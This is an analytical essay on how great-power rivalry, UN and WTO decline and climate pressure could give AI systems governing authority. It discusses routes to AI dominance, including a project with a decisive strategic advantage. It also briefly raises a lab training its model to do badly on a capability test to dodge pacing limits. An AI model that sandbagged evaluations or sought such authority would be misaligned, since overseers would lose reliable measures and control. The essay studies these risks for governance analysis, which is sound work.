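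The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others, and the resolution scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

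Neither UN body can bind a state. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that companies and civil-society groups take part in many international AI forums, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and carry out the commitments, which are mostly soft law. None of the four powers has offered an AI system a share in those decisions, so any authority AI gains from their rivalry will be a side effect.

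### Rules that travel with the software

An AI system carries its maker's choices, such as which requests it refuses, which sources it relies on and what it does when data are missing. Suppose twenty governments buy the same American package to check methane permits, and the software assumes that a well with a broken sensor leaks at the regional average. All twenty now share a rule on missing data that no treaty contains and no parliament debated. If the supplier changes this assumption in an update, the rule changes in all twenty countries on the same day.

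Exporters can attach conditions to AI hardware. In November 2026 the United States agreed to license up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that US companies run there. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and American officials will monitor compliance continuously. These terms give the United States lasting influence over who uses the chips, but not over how a Qatari ministry handles a permit application.

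The evidence that exported models change foreign governments' decisions is much weaker. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended more escalation for some countries than for others, so a buyer could import a bias without knowing it. But those tests used invented crises, and a ministry can adjust a system or ignore its advice.

The export programme is also too new to have changed much. Axios reports in *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) that the rollout was late and at times confused. A place on the menu guarantees neither a buyer nor an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals companies would have made anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies on the menu, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If so, many governments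 were using American software before the programme began.

Even the rules on standards are less strict than Kimmitt's slogan suggests. Officials consider whether a package's security measures meet American standards, but they will also accept comparable frameworks that suit the target market.

Rivalry between the United States and China encourages the spread of AI systems to other governments, but it also limits the suppliers' power over them. A government with offers from both countries can ask each supplier for better terms, including a copy of the model on its own servers. Its bargaining position weakens once its records and staff depend on one system. This dependence gives power to the supplier and the supplier's government. The AI system gains authority only when the government using it lets it decide cases, and a government that adopts software quickly to please an ally may not consider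 that step carefully.

### Delegating to keep up

A government may delegate decisions to AI because it expects a rival to do so, as with the two foreign ministries that each gained by dropping human review. The pressure to delegate is strong in cyber-defence, where software can change tactics every hour while a committee meets only once a week.

Officials talk as if they were in a race. David Fogel of the US Commerce Department called AI exports "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Such talk shows that officials feel pressure to sell quickly, but not that this pressure has led them to delegate any decision to AI.

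*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, presents a model in which competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched. In this model, investment in safety can also increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Similarly, a modest improvement in reliability might persuade two nervous governments to hand treaty administration to AI systems several years earlier than they would have if the systems had remained plainly unreliable.

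This argument applies poorly to negotiations over rules, because speed seldom decides their outcome. WAICO took almost a year to get from proposal to signature, and in a process that slow, a delegate loses little by taking a night to think.

The volume of work could matter more than speed. Technical standards committees work largely through written proposals. If a delegation's engineers can study 20 proposals a month and a rival uses AI to submit 200, they can read only a tenth of them. They would probably use AI to read the rest, and some of their country's objections would then originate with the AI. This would affect small states first. Natorski notes that even now only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. This route to AI authority is plausible but conjectural.

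### Deadlock and the demand for an arbiter

Rivals that cannot agree might turn to an AI system because it seems to belong to neither of them. The first half of that argument, that rivals cannot agree, has good support. Natorski describes hundreds of guidelines and principles but no comprehensive global framework. CFG blames falling trust between the United States and China and the lack of any reliable way to verify compliance. It suspects that meaningful cooperation may come only after serious incidents.

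An arbiter's appeal in a deadlock depends on what each side gets without a deal. Suppose the United States and China must choose between two technical standards. The American one is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China, the Chinese one is worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China, and failure to agree is worth 1 to each. An arbiter that is equally likely to choose either standard is worth 2.5 on average to each country, so both should accept it. China should accept even an arbiter with a 90% chance of choosing the American standard, since it would get 2.1 on average, compared with 1 if they fail to agree.

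If China gathered enough partners to make going alone worth 2.2, it would still accept the fair arbiter but refuse the biased one. At 2.6, it would refuse both. Deadlock therefore creates demand for an arbiter only while going alone is worth less than accepting one, and each new member of a bloc raises the value of going alone.

A coin toss would settle the dispute in this example as well as an AI arbiter would. An AI arbiter has an advantage only if it can find a third standard that both sides prefer, or settle disputed facts that people cannot. It would also need trust from both governments, which is lacking. Part of the present dispute is about whether any international body should have authority over AI, and no arbiter can settle that question for a government that denies the arbiter's right to rule on it.

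World trade law offers a partial test of whether deadlocked governments will turn to AI. The appeal body of the World Trade Organization has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. In response, the EU, China and other members set up an alternative appeal procedure among themselves in 2020, but it uses human arbitrators and the United States has not joined. There is no comparable evidence that deadlocked governments will choose an AI system.

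### Why rivals may build separate systems

Competition could also prevent any AI system from gaining global authority, because neither the United States nor China will accept a system that the other built. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably see an American system that administered worldwide limits on AI in much the same way.

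The rivals did agree on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later. Boudreaux and colleagues write that this became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Rivals might likewise agree to a shared AI system only once neither side expects to win. The treaty also placed heavier duties on countries without nuclear weapons than on those that had them, and states outside the leading group could fear similar treatment under a shared AI system.

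Some groundwork for separate systems exists. The American programme excludes companies from countries of concern at every level. In August 2026 the State Department also started a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). WAICO gives China a forum for guidelines that its partners could adopt together.

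These groups are still far from closed blocs. Indonesia and Brazil helped to found WAICO and are also on the list of countries that need American licences for advanced chips, which shows that a country can join China's organisation while American chips still matter to it. The overlap is not evidence that Washington is punishing WAICO members, because the stated reason for the licences is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in those countries. Many governments will want to keep ties with both powers, which makes it difficult for either to impose one system on its partners.

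If closed blocs did form, AI could have a great deal of authority within each bloc but none over the world as a whole. A leading power could press its partners to use its system for customs, payments or emissions permits, and a small member would have few alternatives. Disputes between blocs would be harder to settle. In the methane case, an American-built system might estimate the leak at 40,000 tonnes and a Chinese-built one at 25,000. Each government would have reason to believe its own system, and neither could easily inspect the other's. Diplomats would have to handle the dispute as they do now when national agencies disagree, but with less chance of understanding where the two numbers came from.

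Blocs might later join their AI systems, much as rival American and Chinese systems design Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. That would require two conditions that the present rivalry does not create: AI systems that can bargain for their countries, and governments willing to let them.

### Proposals to slow the race

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request conflicts with the US government's opposition to global governance of AI, though that opposition may not extend to a deal with China alone. In September the administration proposed an incident alert system, which shows that it is willing to discuss AI risks directly with Beijing.

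Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants US legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would slow the process by which AI systems help to build more powerful successors, but American law cannot impose it on Chinese companies. If the American lead were six months and China did not adopt the same wait, two 90-day waits could use up nearly all of that lead. The loss would be smaller in practice because companies could do other research in the meantime.

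That cost makes the plan politically difficult. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. One company could hold back voluntarily without losing much, but this would have little effect. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

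On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

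An AI administrator could easily check a numerical limit of this kind. But each government would have to be sure that the other had submitted its best model and had not trained it to do badly on the test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. American companies would have to settle that disagreement before their government could offer the measure to China.

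## The weakening of international institutions

Governments that build rival AI systems and rival organisations have less reason to support the international organisations they share. Many of these are short of money and staff, and some can no longer take important decisions, but few are close to shutting down. AI could do some of the work of the missing staff, but it cannot replace the agreement of governments when a decision requires it.

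An organisation declines when it loses money, staff or members. It is paralysed when its members cannot agree to use its powers. It is replaced when governments take the same work to another body, and dissolved when it ceases to exist.

### The UN's money and staff

Member states pay for most of the UN's core work through a regular budget and for peacekeeping through a separate one. United Nations records show that on 30 September 2025, 57 countries still owed $1.87 billion to the regular budget, including $1.5 billion owed by the United States. A year later the total had fallen to $1.46 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). The United States had paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September, plus $102 million for peacekeeping, but still owed more than $4 billion across the two budgets. Members together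 owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to Bhardwaj's *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (2026).

An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit its members for unspent money, even when it was unspent because they had never paid it. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it holds. Under the old rule the UN would have given up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change would keep the UN running but that repairs were still needed.

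The United Nations has cut its staff by a larger share than its spending. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed reducing the 2026 regular budget by 15% and its posts by 19%, or 2,681 jobs (United Nations records). The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before (Navarro, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, and Guterres proposed cutting the budget by a further 1.2% for 2027 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026).

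China and Japan, like the United States, want a leaner UN. When the Assembly adopted the 2026 budget, China urged the Secretariat to remove redundancies and Japan called for stronger budget discipline beyond 2027, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The UN may therefore not restore the lost posts even if the United States pays its debt.

### Withdrawals, vetoes and blocked appeals

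The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026. In a memorandum that month, the US president ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 more organisations and bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. The WHO's other members had already approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth below the original proposal, but had also agreed to raise their mandatory dues by 20%.

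Paralysis is clearest in the Security Council. Its permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024. In June and September 2025, 14 of the Council's 15 members voted for a ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States vetoed the resolution each time. Since 2022 every veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly, which can criticise the veto but not overturn it.

At the World Trade Organization, panels still hear disputes, but the losing country can leave a ruling without legal force by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel ore exports, which the European Union had challenged. More than 50 of the organisation's 166 members take part in a substitute appeal procedure set up in 2020, and have agreed not to block rulings this way in disputes with each other. Arbitrators under this procedure issued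 their first award in 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries.

### New bodies beside the old ones

China has founded organisations alongside the UN, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In May 2025 more than 30 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to establish the International Organization for Mediation, which offers to settle disputes between states. Its founders set it up for human mediators, but it could one day use AI as a mediator.

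The United States prefers looser groups that it leads. One is Pax Silica, which Chatham House, a British research institute, describes as a coalition built on secure supply chains and economic advantage, with little of the older appeal to shared democratic principles. Another is the Board of Peace, which President Trump chairs. The Security Council endorsed the board in November 2025 to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza, but the charter that leaders signed two months later does not mention Gaza. The charter exempts a country from the three-year limit on membership if it contributes more than $1 billion in the first year.

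These bodies duplicate parts of the UN's work, but so far none has replaced the UN. Most of their members have kept their UN seats.

### How international organisations end

International organisations end fairly often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) cites research by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average. About 28% of them were replaced by a successor, 27% were dissolved by their members, 22% became inactive, and 19% merged with another body.

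Most of the organisations that died were small. In a similar list of 534 organisations, Dijkstra and Debre found that 33% of minor ones had died, but only 10% of major ones (those with many members, a large staff or highly developed institutions). They count 21 major organisations that died in two centuries, including the League of Nations. Large organisations last because they are expensive to replace, because governments find new uses for them, and because their officials resist closure. This record suggests that the UN is far more likely to shrink than to disappear.

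A large enough shock could end an international institution. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) identifies external shocks as a leading reason that such organisations cease to exist. In the 1940s, 29% of the international organisations then in existence ended.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. These findings apply only loosely to US withdrawals, because the data stop in 2014 and the United States is more than a regional power. The World Health Organization's experience fits them so far. Argentina followed the United States in leaving, but most members stayed and agreed to pay more.

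However, an international organisation can survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She used a standard model to predict how much each organisation's members would trade with one another, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She counted an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least that much, and as a "zombie" if they traded less. She counted organisations as dead if a standard yearbook omitted them or listed them as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

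Trade is a crude test of whether an organisation works, because an organisation can fail at its original purpose and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, as Gray notes, but built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Even so, counting the organisations that exist greatly overstates how much they do.

Gray attributes much of the difference to whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them act without political interference. The secretariat of the Caribbean Community, in Guyana, once recruited the region's best candidates, but it struggled to fill senior posts as conditions in the capital worsened. The UN could face a similar problem because it reduced its staff partly through voluntary departures, and people who can easily find other jobs are often the most willing to leave.

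### From staff cuts to AI

As international institutions weaken, AI systems could gain authority in stages. An organisation that loses staff uses software to keep up. Where it still falls behind, companies or governments with better AI offer its services themselves. In a crisis, governments then accept a system they would have refused in calmer times.

The effect of the first stage depends on how much spare capacity the organisation has. The treaty secretariat whose two experts could check 1,600 cases a year could still check 1,296 after a 19% cut in their hours, so it would not need to automate if it received 1,000 cases a year. If it lost one expert instead, it could check only 800, and the backlog would grow by 200 a year. The remaining expert might then let an AI system decide the simple cases, and the system would become an administrator without anyone amending the treaty.

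There is little sign of this at the UN. According to Global Issues, Guterres's list of Secretariat reforms included consolidating payroll, sharing administrative offices, and moving work to cheaper cities, but not AI. UN bodies do use AI for translation and consultation, though some of those projects began before the cuts. An organisation that cannot count on having cash in September is also badly placed to build and test an AI system for legal decisions, even though a chatbot subscription costs very little.

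Chatham House says that international institutions lack the technical capacity to keep pace with AI and that spending cuts are widening the gap. Companies have far more money to fill it. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026, roughly 150 times the UN's regular budget.

Suppose the treaty secretariat in the methane dispute could no longer afford to analyse satellite images, and a company offered to do it for free. The treaty would still name the secretariat as the judge, but the company's AI system would produce the number that determined the outcome.

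The country that lost would have good reason to reject a private company's estimate. Chatham House argues that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence and who has the authority to assess it. That disagreement makes a trusted source of facts more valuable but any new source harder to trust, particularly if its owner is based in one of the rival powers.

### What governments accept in a crisis

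A crisis lowers the value of keeping things as they are. Suppose a working institution is worth 6 to a government, and an untested AI substitute has a 60% chance of being worth 6 and a 40% chance of being worth −4. The substitute is worth 2 on average, so the government keeps the institution. If a crisis reduces the institution's value to 1, the substitute becomes the better of the two. But if the government could also join a small, human-run group of allies, worth 3, it would choose that instead. An AI system therefore has to be better than every other option, not just the failing institution.

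When an international body has stopped working, governments have usually been able to set up a replacement themselves. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Seven months later, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. Monitoring sanctions is a promising task for AI because it involves searching ship movements, satellite images and company records. The team's officials may well use AI for this, but the governments still decide what to publish.

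Governments responded even more cautiously to the UN's cash crisis. Although the UN faced a real risk of running out of money, they changed only one accounting rule, and only for four years. Chatham House also expects that lasting cooperation on rules for AI may come only after a crisis. But a disaster involving AI could make governments more willing to agree on such rules and less willing to let an AI system administer them.

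In these examples, diplomats had months to find a substitute. If a financial panic or a cyberattack left them only hours, they might have to use whatever system was already running. That system would probably belong to a national government or a company, since neither needs a treaty to adopt one.

### What AI cannot repair

In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) advises reformers to find out whether an organisation lacks political support or the capacity to do its work. AI can help with capacity, for example by drafting reports for a secretariat with too few lawyers, but a better draft would not persuade a government that does not want the organisation to succeed.

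Much of the present weakness of international institutions is political. India's delegate told the UN's budget committee that one member owed more than 90% of the regular budget's arrears, according to The New Indian Express. That member is evidently the United States, which can afford to pay. If AI made the UN 20% cheaper to run, the United States could still withhold its share. Qualified people are available to serve as judges at the World Trade Organization, but its members must approve them, and would have to approve an AI judge too. In the Security Council, an AI mediator might find wording that avoids some vetoes, but only where a permanent member objects to a resolution's wording rather than its purpose.

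AI is better suited to technical organisations whose members still want the work done but no longer pay for enough people to do it. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, technical and scientific organisations were less likely than others to end, and those that did end were more likely to merge or have a successor, which suggests that demand for their work lasts. An AI system that classified patents or checked shipping data could gain practical authority in such an organisation without attracting much political attention.

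### Who would be left to delegate

An international organisation that no longer exists cannot delegate powers to an AI system. Governments would first need to agree on a new treaty, which can be very difficult. The members of the League of Nations replaced it only after a world war. Even if governments did create a new body, they could give its powers to people instead of an AI system.

Gray argues that stagnant organisations can preserve their legal authority and institutional memory by continuing to meet, and can adapt when politics changes. A half-empty secretariat with valid powers could therefore be an easy place to install an AI administrator, because few officials would be left to object or offer an alternative. But the AI's rulings would have little effect if governments had already stopped listening to the organisation. Some organisations decline until they stop meeting, though nobody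 officially dissolves them. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, this happened to the Elbe and Oder river commissions.

Even deadlocked institutions can usually still make some decisions. The Security Council could not agree on a ceasefire in Gaza in September 2025, but two months later it gave the Board of Peace authority there because Russia and China abstained. It could in principle give an AI system a narrow task in the same way, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

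Eleven allies could adopt a shared AI monitor faster and more easily than the UN's 193 members could, and a group that already shares intelligence would have better data for it. But the monitor would have no authority over countries outside the group, which would often be the ones it was set up to watch.

### Effects on the three routes

| Condition | Agreement between states | Dominance by one AI project | Gradual reliance |
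|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Hinders it, because fewer experts are available to negotiate terms and check the AI system | Little effect | Helps it where members still want the service |
| Paralysis | Blocks delegation by the paralysed body, but may push willing states into a separate treaty | Helps slightly, because other countries lose a way to respond together | Little effect on the blocked decisions; routine work may still shift to AI |
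| Replacement | Helps within a group of allies and hinders a worldwide agreement | Helps if the leading country supplies the group's AI systems | Helps within each group |
| Dissolution | Blocks it until states sign a new treaty | Helps slightly, for the same reason as paralysis | Stops it in that body, though a company or government may take over the work |

The decline of international institutions is most strongly linked to gradual reliance on AI, because that scenario needs no new decision by governments. So far, however, the UN's own cuts offer the least direct evidence for this link. Institutional weakness matters least to the scenario in which one AI project becomes dominant. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both hold vetoes on the Security Council, so even a well-funded Council could not order either country to stop such a project.

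## Climate pressure

Climate change gives governments a reason to strengthen international institutions, but many of those institutions are losing money and members. Slow progress on climate change has led some writers to ask whether experts or machines should make the decisions instead.

### Warming and the talks in Antalya

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries promised to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Warming averaged about 1.47°C from January to September 2026, according to *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, is adding to the heat. The WMO expects it to reach record strength by December, according to its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026).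 The first full week on record above 2°C came in November, as Baddour (2026) reports in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*.

Scientists judge the Paris limits by averages over decades, so one hot year does not break them. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human activity had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

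The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), UN climate chief Simon Stiell writes that warming would fall to about 2.6°C if countries carried out all their pledges. He adds that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN-convened cooperation. That comparison probably overstates the talks' effect, since solar panels and batteries would have become cheaper anyway, if more slowly.

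The UN climate conference COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main text, the Antalya Pact. The European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pact contained no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or to increase climate finance, the money that richer countries provide to poorer ones. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

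Governments adopted smaller decisions, including a three-year extension of a programme on fairness in the shift away from fossil fuels. But they could not agree on how the talks should make decisions in future, so that question moves to next year's agenda. Because members of the UN climate convention have never adopted a general voting rule, they decide by consensus, which lets a few determined governments block a text that most would accept.

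### Why climate is hard to govern

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. Suppose there are 50 identical countries, and each can spend $50 to cut a tonne that would do $200 of damage worldwide. A country that acts alone pays $50 and avoids only $4 of damage to itself. If all 50 act, each avoids $200 of damage and comes out $150 ahead. But a country that leaves the cuts to the other 49 avoids $196 of damage and pays nothing, so it does better still.

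Cheap clean energy makes this problem smaller. Stiell says that more than 90% of new renewable power projects generate electricity more cheaply than their fossil equivalents, so countries have a financial reason to build them even without a treaty. The harder emissions cuts involve closing plants that are still profitable and paying for changes in countries that can't afford them. At Antalya, governments also failed to agree on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, or preparing for a hotter climate.

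Delaying emissions cuts makes it harder to limit warming. Even on the lowest path that UNEP now considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before it falls, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That path requires emissions in 2035 to be 45% below their 2025 level, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. A 45% cut spread evenly over ten years means reducing emissions by 5.8% a year. If emissions stayed level until 2030, countries would have to cut them by 11.3% a year to reach the same level by 2035. The extra emissions would also raise peak warming, by about 0.1°C for every five years at the current level, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, which reports on the same UNEP assessment.

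Governments can also leave climate agreements. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in January 2026. UNEP had estimated that the withdrawal and related policy changes would add about 0.1°C to warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

AI can supply better information for these decisions. Michalak and Platt (2026) expect it to speed up improvements in the models that support climate action, which would make it a more useful adviser. But the governments in Antalya were stuck because they disagreed about who should give up what, not because they lacked a forecast.

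An AI system would have little to administer under the Paris Agreement, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Software could check national emissions reports and, if governments agreed on a methane cap, help enforce it. Stiell wants the UN climate secretariat to identify areas of convergence and propose solutions, as a mediator would, but his plan relies on the staff's experience and relationships and does not mention AI.

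### Four versions of 2045

Climate researchers have long used scenarios, but the standard set leaves out much of what AI might change, according to a commentary described by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). A study in *AI & Society* considers AI and climate change together with global governance. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* summarizes the study's method and results.

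The researchers began with the history and theory of the three fields. They chose 2045 as the date, worked out several paths for each field, combined the paths into four worlds, and wrote a fictional story about each world. Their aim was to provoke debate about which paths might lead to sustainability and justice, not to predict the future. For emissions, they used the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), a standard set of trajectories for greenhouse gases.

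| World in 2045 | Emissions | AI development | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate anarchy | High (RCP 8.5, above 4°C by 2100) | Unrestricted acceleration | Powerful companies |
| Voluntary norms | Medium (about RCP 4.5–6.0) | Restraint | States and others, through shared norms |
| Binding regimes | Medium (about RCP 4.5–6.0) | Rapid acceleration | States, through formal rules |
| World state | Low (RCP 2.6, below 2°C) | Controlled, intensive use | An elected world government |

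In "Under a Texan Sun", the story of corporate anarchy, the company Neos has grown from making deals into a global security business. It has bought military AI and taken over parts of the US armed forces. As heat dries out much of the Earth, Neos sells places in enclosed biospheres with a stable climate. Its geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) makes the weather more volatile elsewhere and forces people to move. A rival company, Alisafe, mobilises against Neos.

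The world state formed after AI-enabled crises and autonomous weapons made people distrust uncontrolled AI. A UN treaty banned such weapons in 2035. The story follows Nnedi, the first leader of the Planetary Intelligence Division, an elected global body that decides which AI projects deserve priority. Most AI infrastructure now serves an international carbon-capture programme, and the skies over New Delhi are clear.

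AI does not rule in either story. The managers of the company Neos use AI to dominate others. This resembles rule by the board of a leading AI project, except that Neos still has serious rivals. In the world state, AI models the climate and supports carbon capture. It advises and perhaps administers, while elected people decide its purpose. For the two middle worlds, the study specifies how fast AI develops and how states cooperate, but neither factor gives an AI system the power to make decisions.

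The pairings are also choices, since four kinds of governance, three levels of emissions and four kinds of AI development allow 48 combinations, and the study explores four. It pairs the world state with low emissions, but a world state could also burn a lot of coal. UNEP's projection of 2.8°C of warming is closest to the two middle worlds, where AI's role in government is least clear.

### The case for a green Leviathan

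The scientist James Lovelock told the *Guardian* in 2010 that it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while" to deal with climate change. The reasoning behind such remarks is that delay does irreversible damage, and parliaments and conferences are slow to act. On this view, experts, or AI systems that know more than any expert, can work out what to do, so people should give them the power to do it.

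In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers a ruler who uses AI to stop people from destroying the conditions for their own survival. He traces the reasoning for such a ruler to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people would rationally submit to an all-powerful ruler to escape a war of everyone against everyone. The ruler Coeckelbergh describes could watch people and give them orders, or could nudge them, steering their choices without forbidding anything. Coeckelbergh opposes this future. He argues that freedom includes the ability to shape a common life with others, so a government that protects people by removing this ability takes away more than a little of their liberty.

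In *Climate Leviathan*, Gilman imagines how such a system might spread. China sells developing countries a "turnkey development package" that includes tools to monitor public opinion. Those countries' leaders buy it to manage economic growth, meet international environmental goals and contain anger about the cost. Meanwhile, Beijing builds institutions meant to impose binding limits on emissions. People still rule in this scenario, and AI makes it easier for them to ignore or suppress objections.

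The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra offers a more limited defence of AI in government in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He assumes that AI has become better than people at forming policy and asks whether there would still be political reasons to refuse it. He considers objections about people's need to take part in politics, legitimacy, transparency, accountability and machines' lack of morality. He concludes that none is decisive if people keep control of society's direction and basic goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup.

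That argument defends a powerful administrator, and it fits national climate policy quite well. A parliament could set a carbon budget and let an AI system work out the cheapest way to stay within it. At the global level, governments dispute the basic goals. An AI system could predict how much warming would follow from each path, but it could not derive from physics how much Germany owes Bangladesh. If it chose an answer and imposed it, it would not meet Sætra's conditions.

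In 2023, Coeckelbergh and Sætra distinguished two political paths for AI in climate policy, one technocratic and the other democratic. They questioned the assumptions behind both, including the belief that technology can solve what is partly a political problem. They also asked at what level of government people should deal with AI and climate change, which neither path settles. Residents of a city can use AI to help them debate a bus lane, but the world's nearly 200 states have no common electorate that could set an AI system's goals.

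In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) respond to technocratic proposals by arguing that designers should place AI within debates among experts and the public, value knowledge that can't be quantified, make room for deliberation in AI decisions, and build separate applications for particular fields. The second principle applies to knowledge such as a fisher's understanding of a changing coast, which might never enter a model that minimises cost. The fourth would rule out a single system for the whole climate.

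Involving people need not take longer overall. *Artificial intelligence, climate change and innovative democratic governance* argues that, under certain conditions, AI tools could help citizens take part and so win support for rapid changes such as rebuilding the energy system. Without that support, a government may have to back down. France planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019 but dropped the increase within weeks of the first "yellow vest" protests in November 2018. An AI system could have designed a better tax, perhaps with refunds for rural drivers, but protesters would still have blocked the roads if it had imposed the same one.

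A green Leviathan would also need the power to make large countries obey. Nobody has found a way to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. An AI project with a decisive strategic advantage could perhaps do so, but it would then rule because of that advantage, with the climate as a justification.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, requires far fewer decisions than cutting emissions, which involves millions of decisions by people who can resist. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a haze of tiny droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had a similar effect, releasing roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooling the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

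The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. How long this would go on depends on emissions. On UNEP's lowest path, a programme to hold warming at 1.5°C would have to offset 0.2–0.3°C at the peak and could wind down before 2100. Under current policies, it would have to offset 1.3°C by 2100, and the amount would still be growing. Simulations suggest that each degree of cooling takes very roughly 10 million tonnes a year, so by 2100 a programme under current policies would release almost as much every year as the Pinatubo eruption did.

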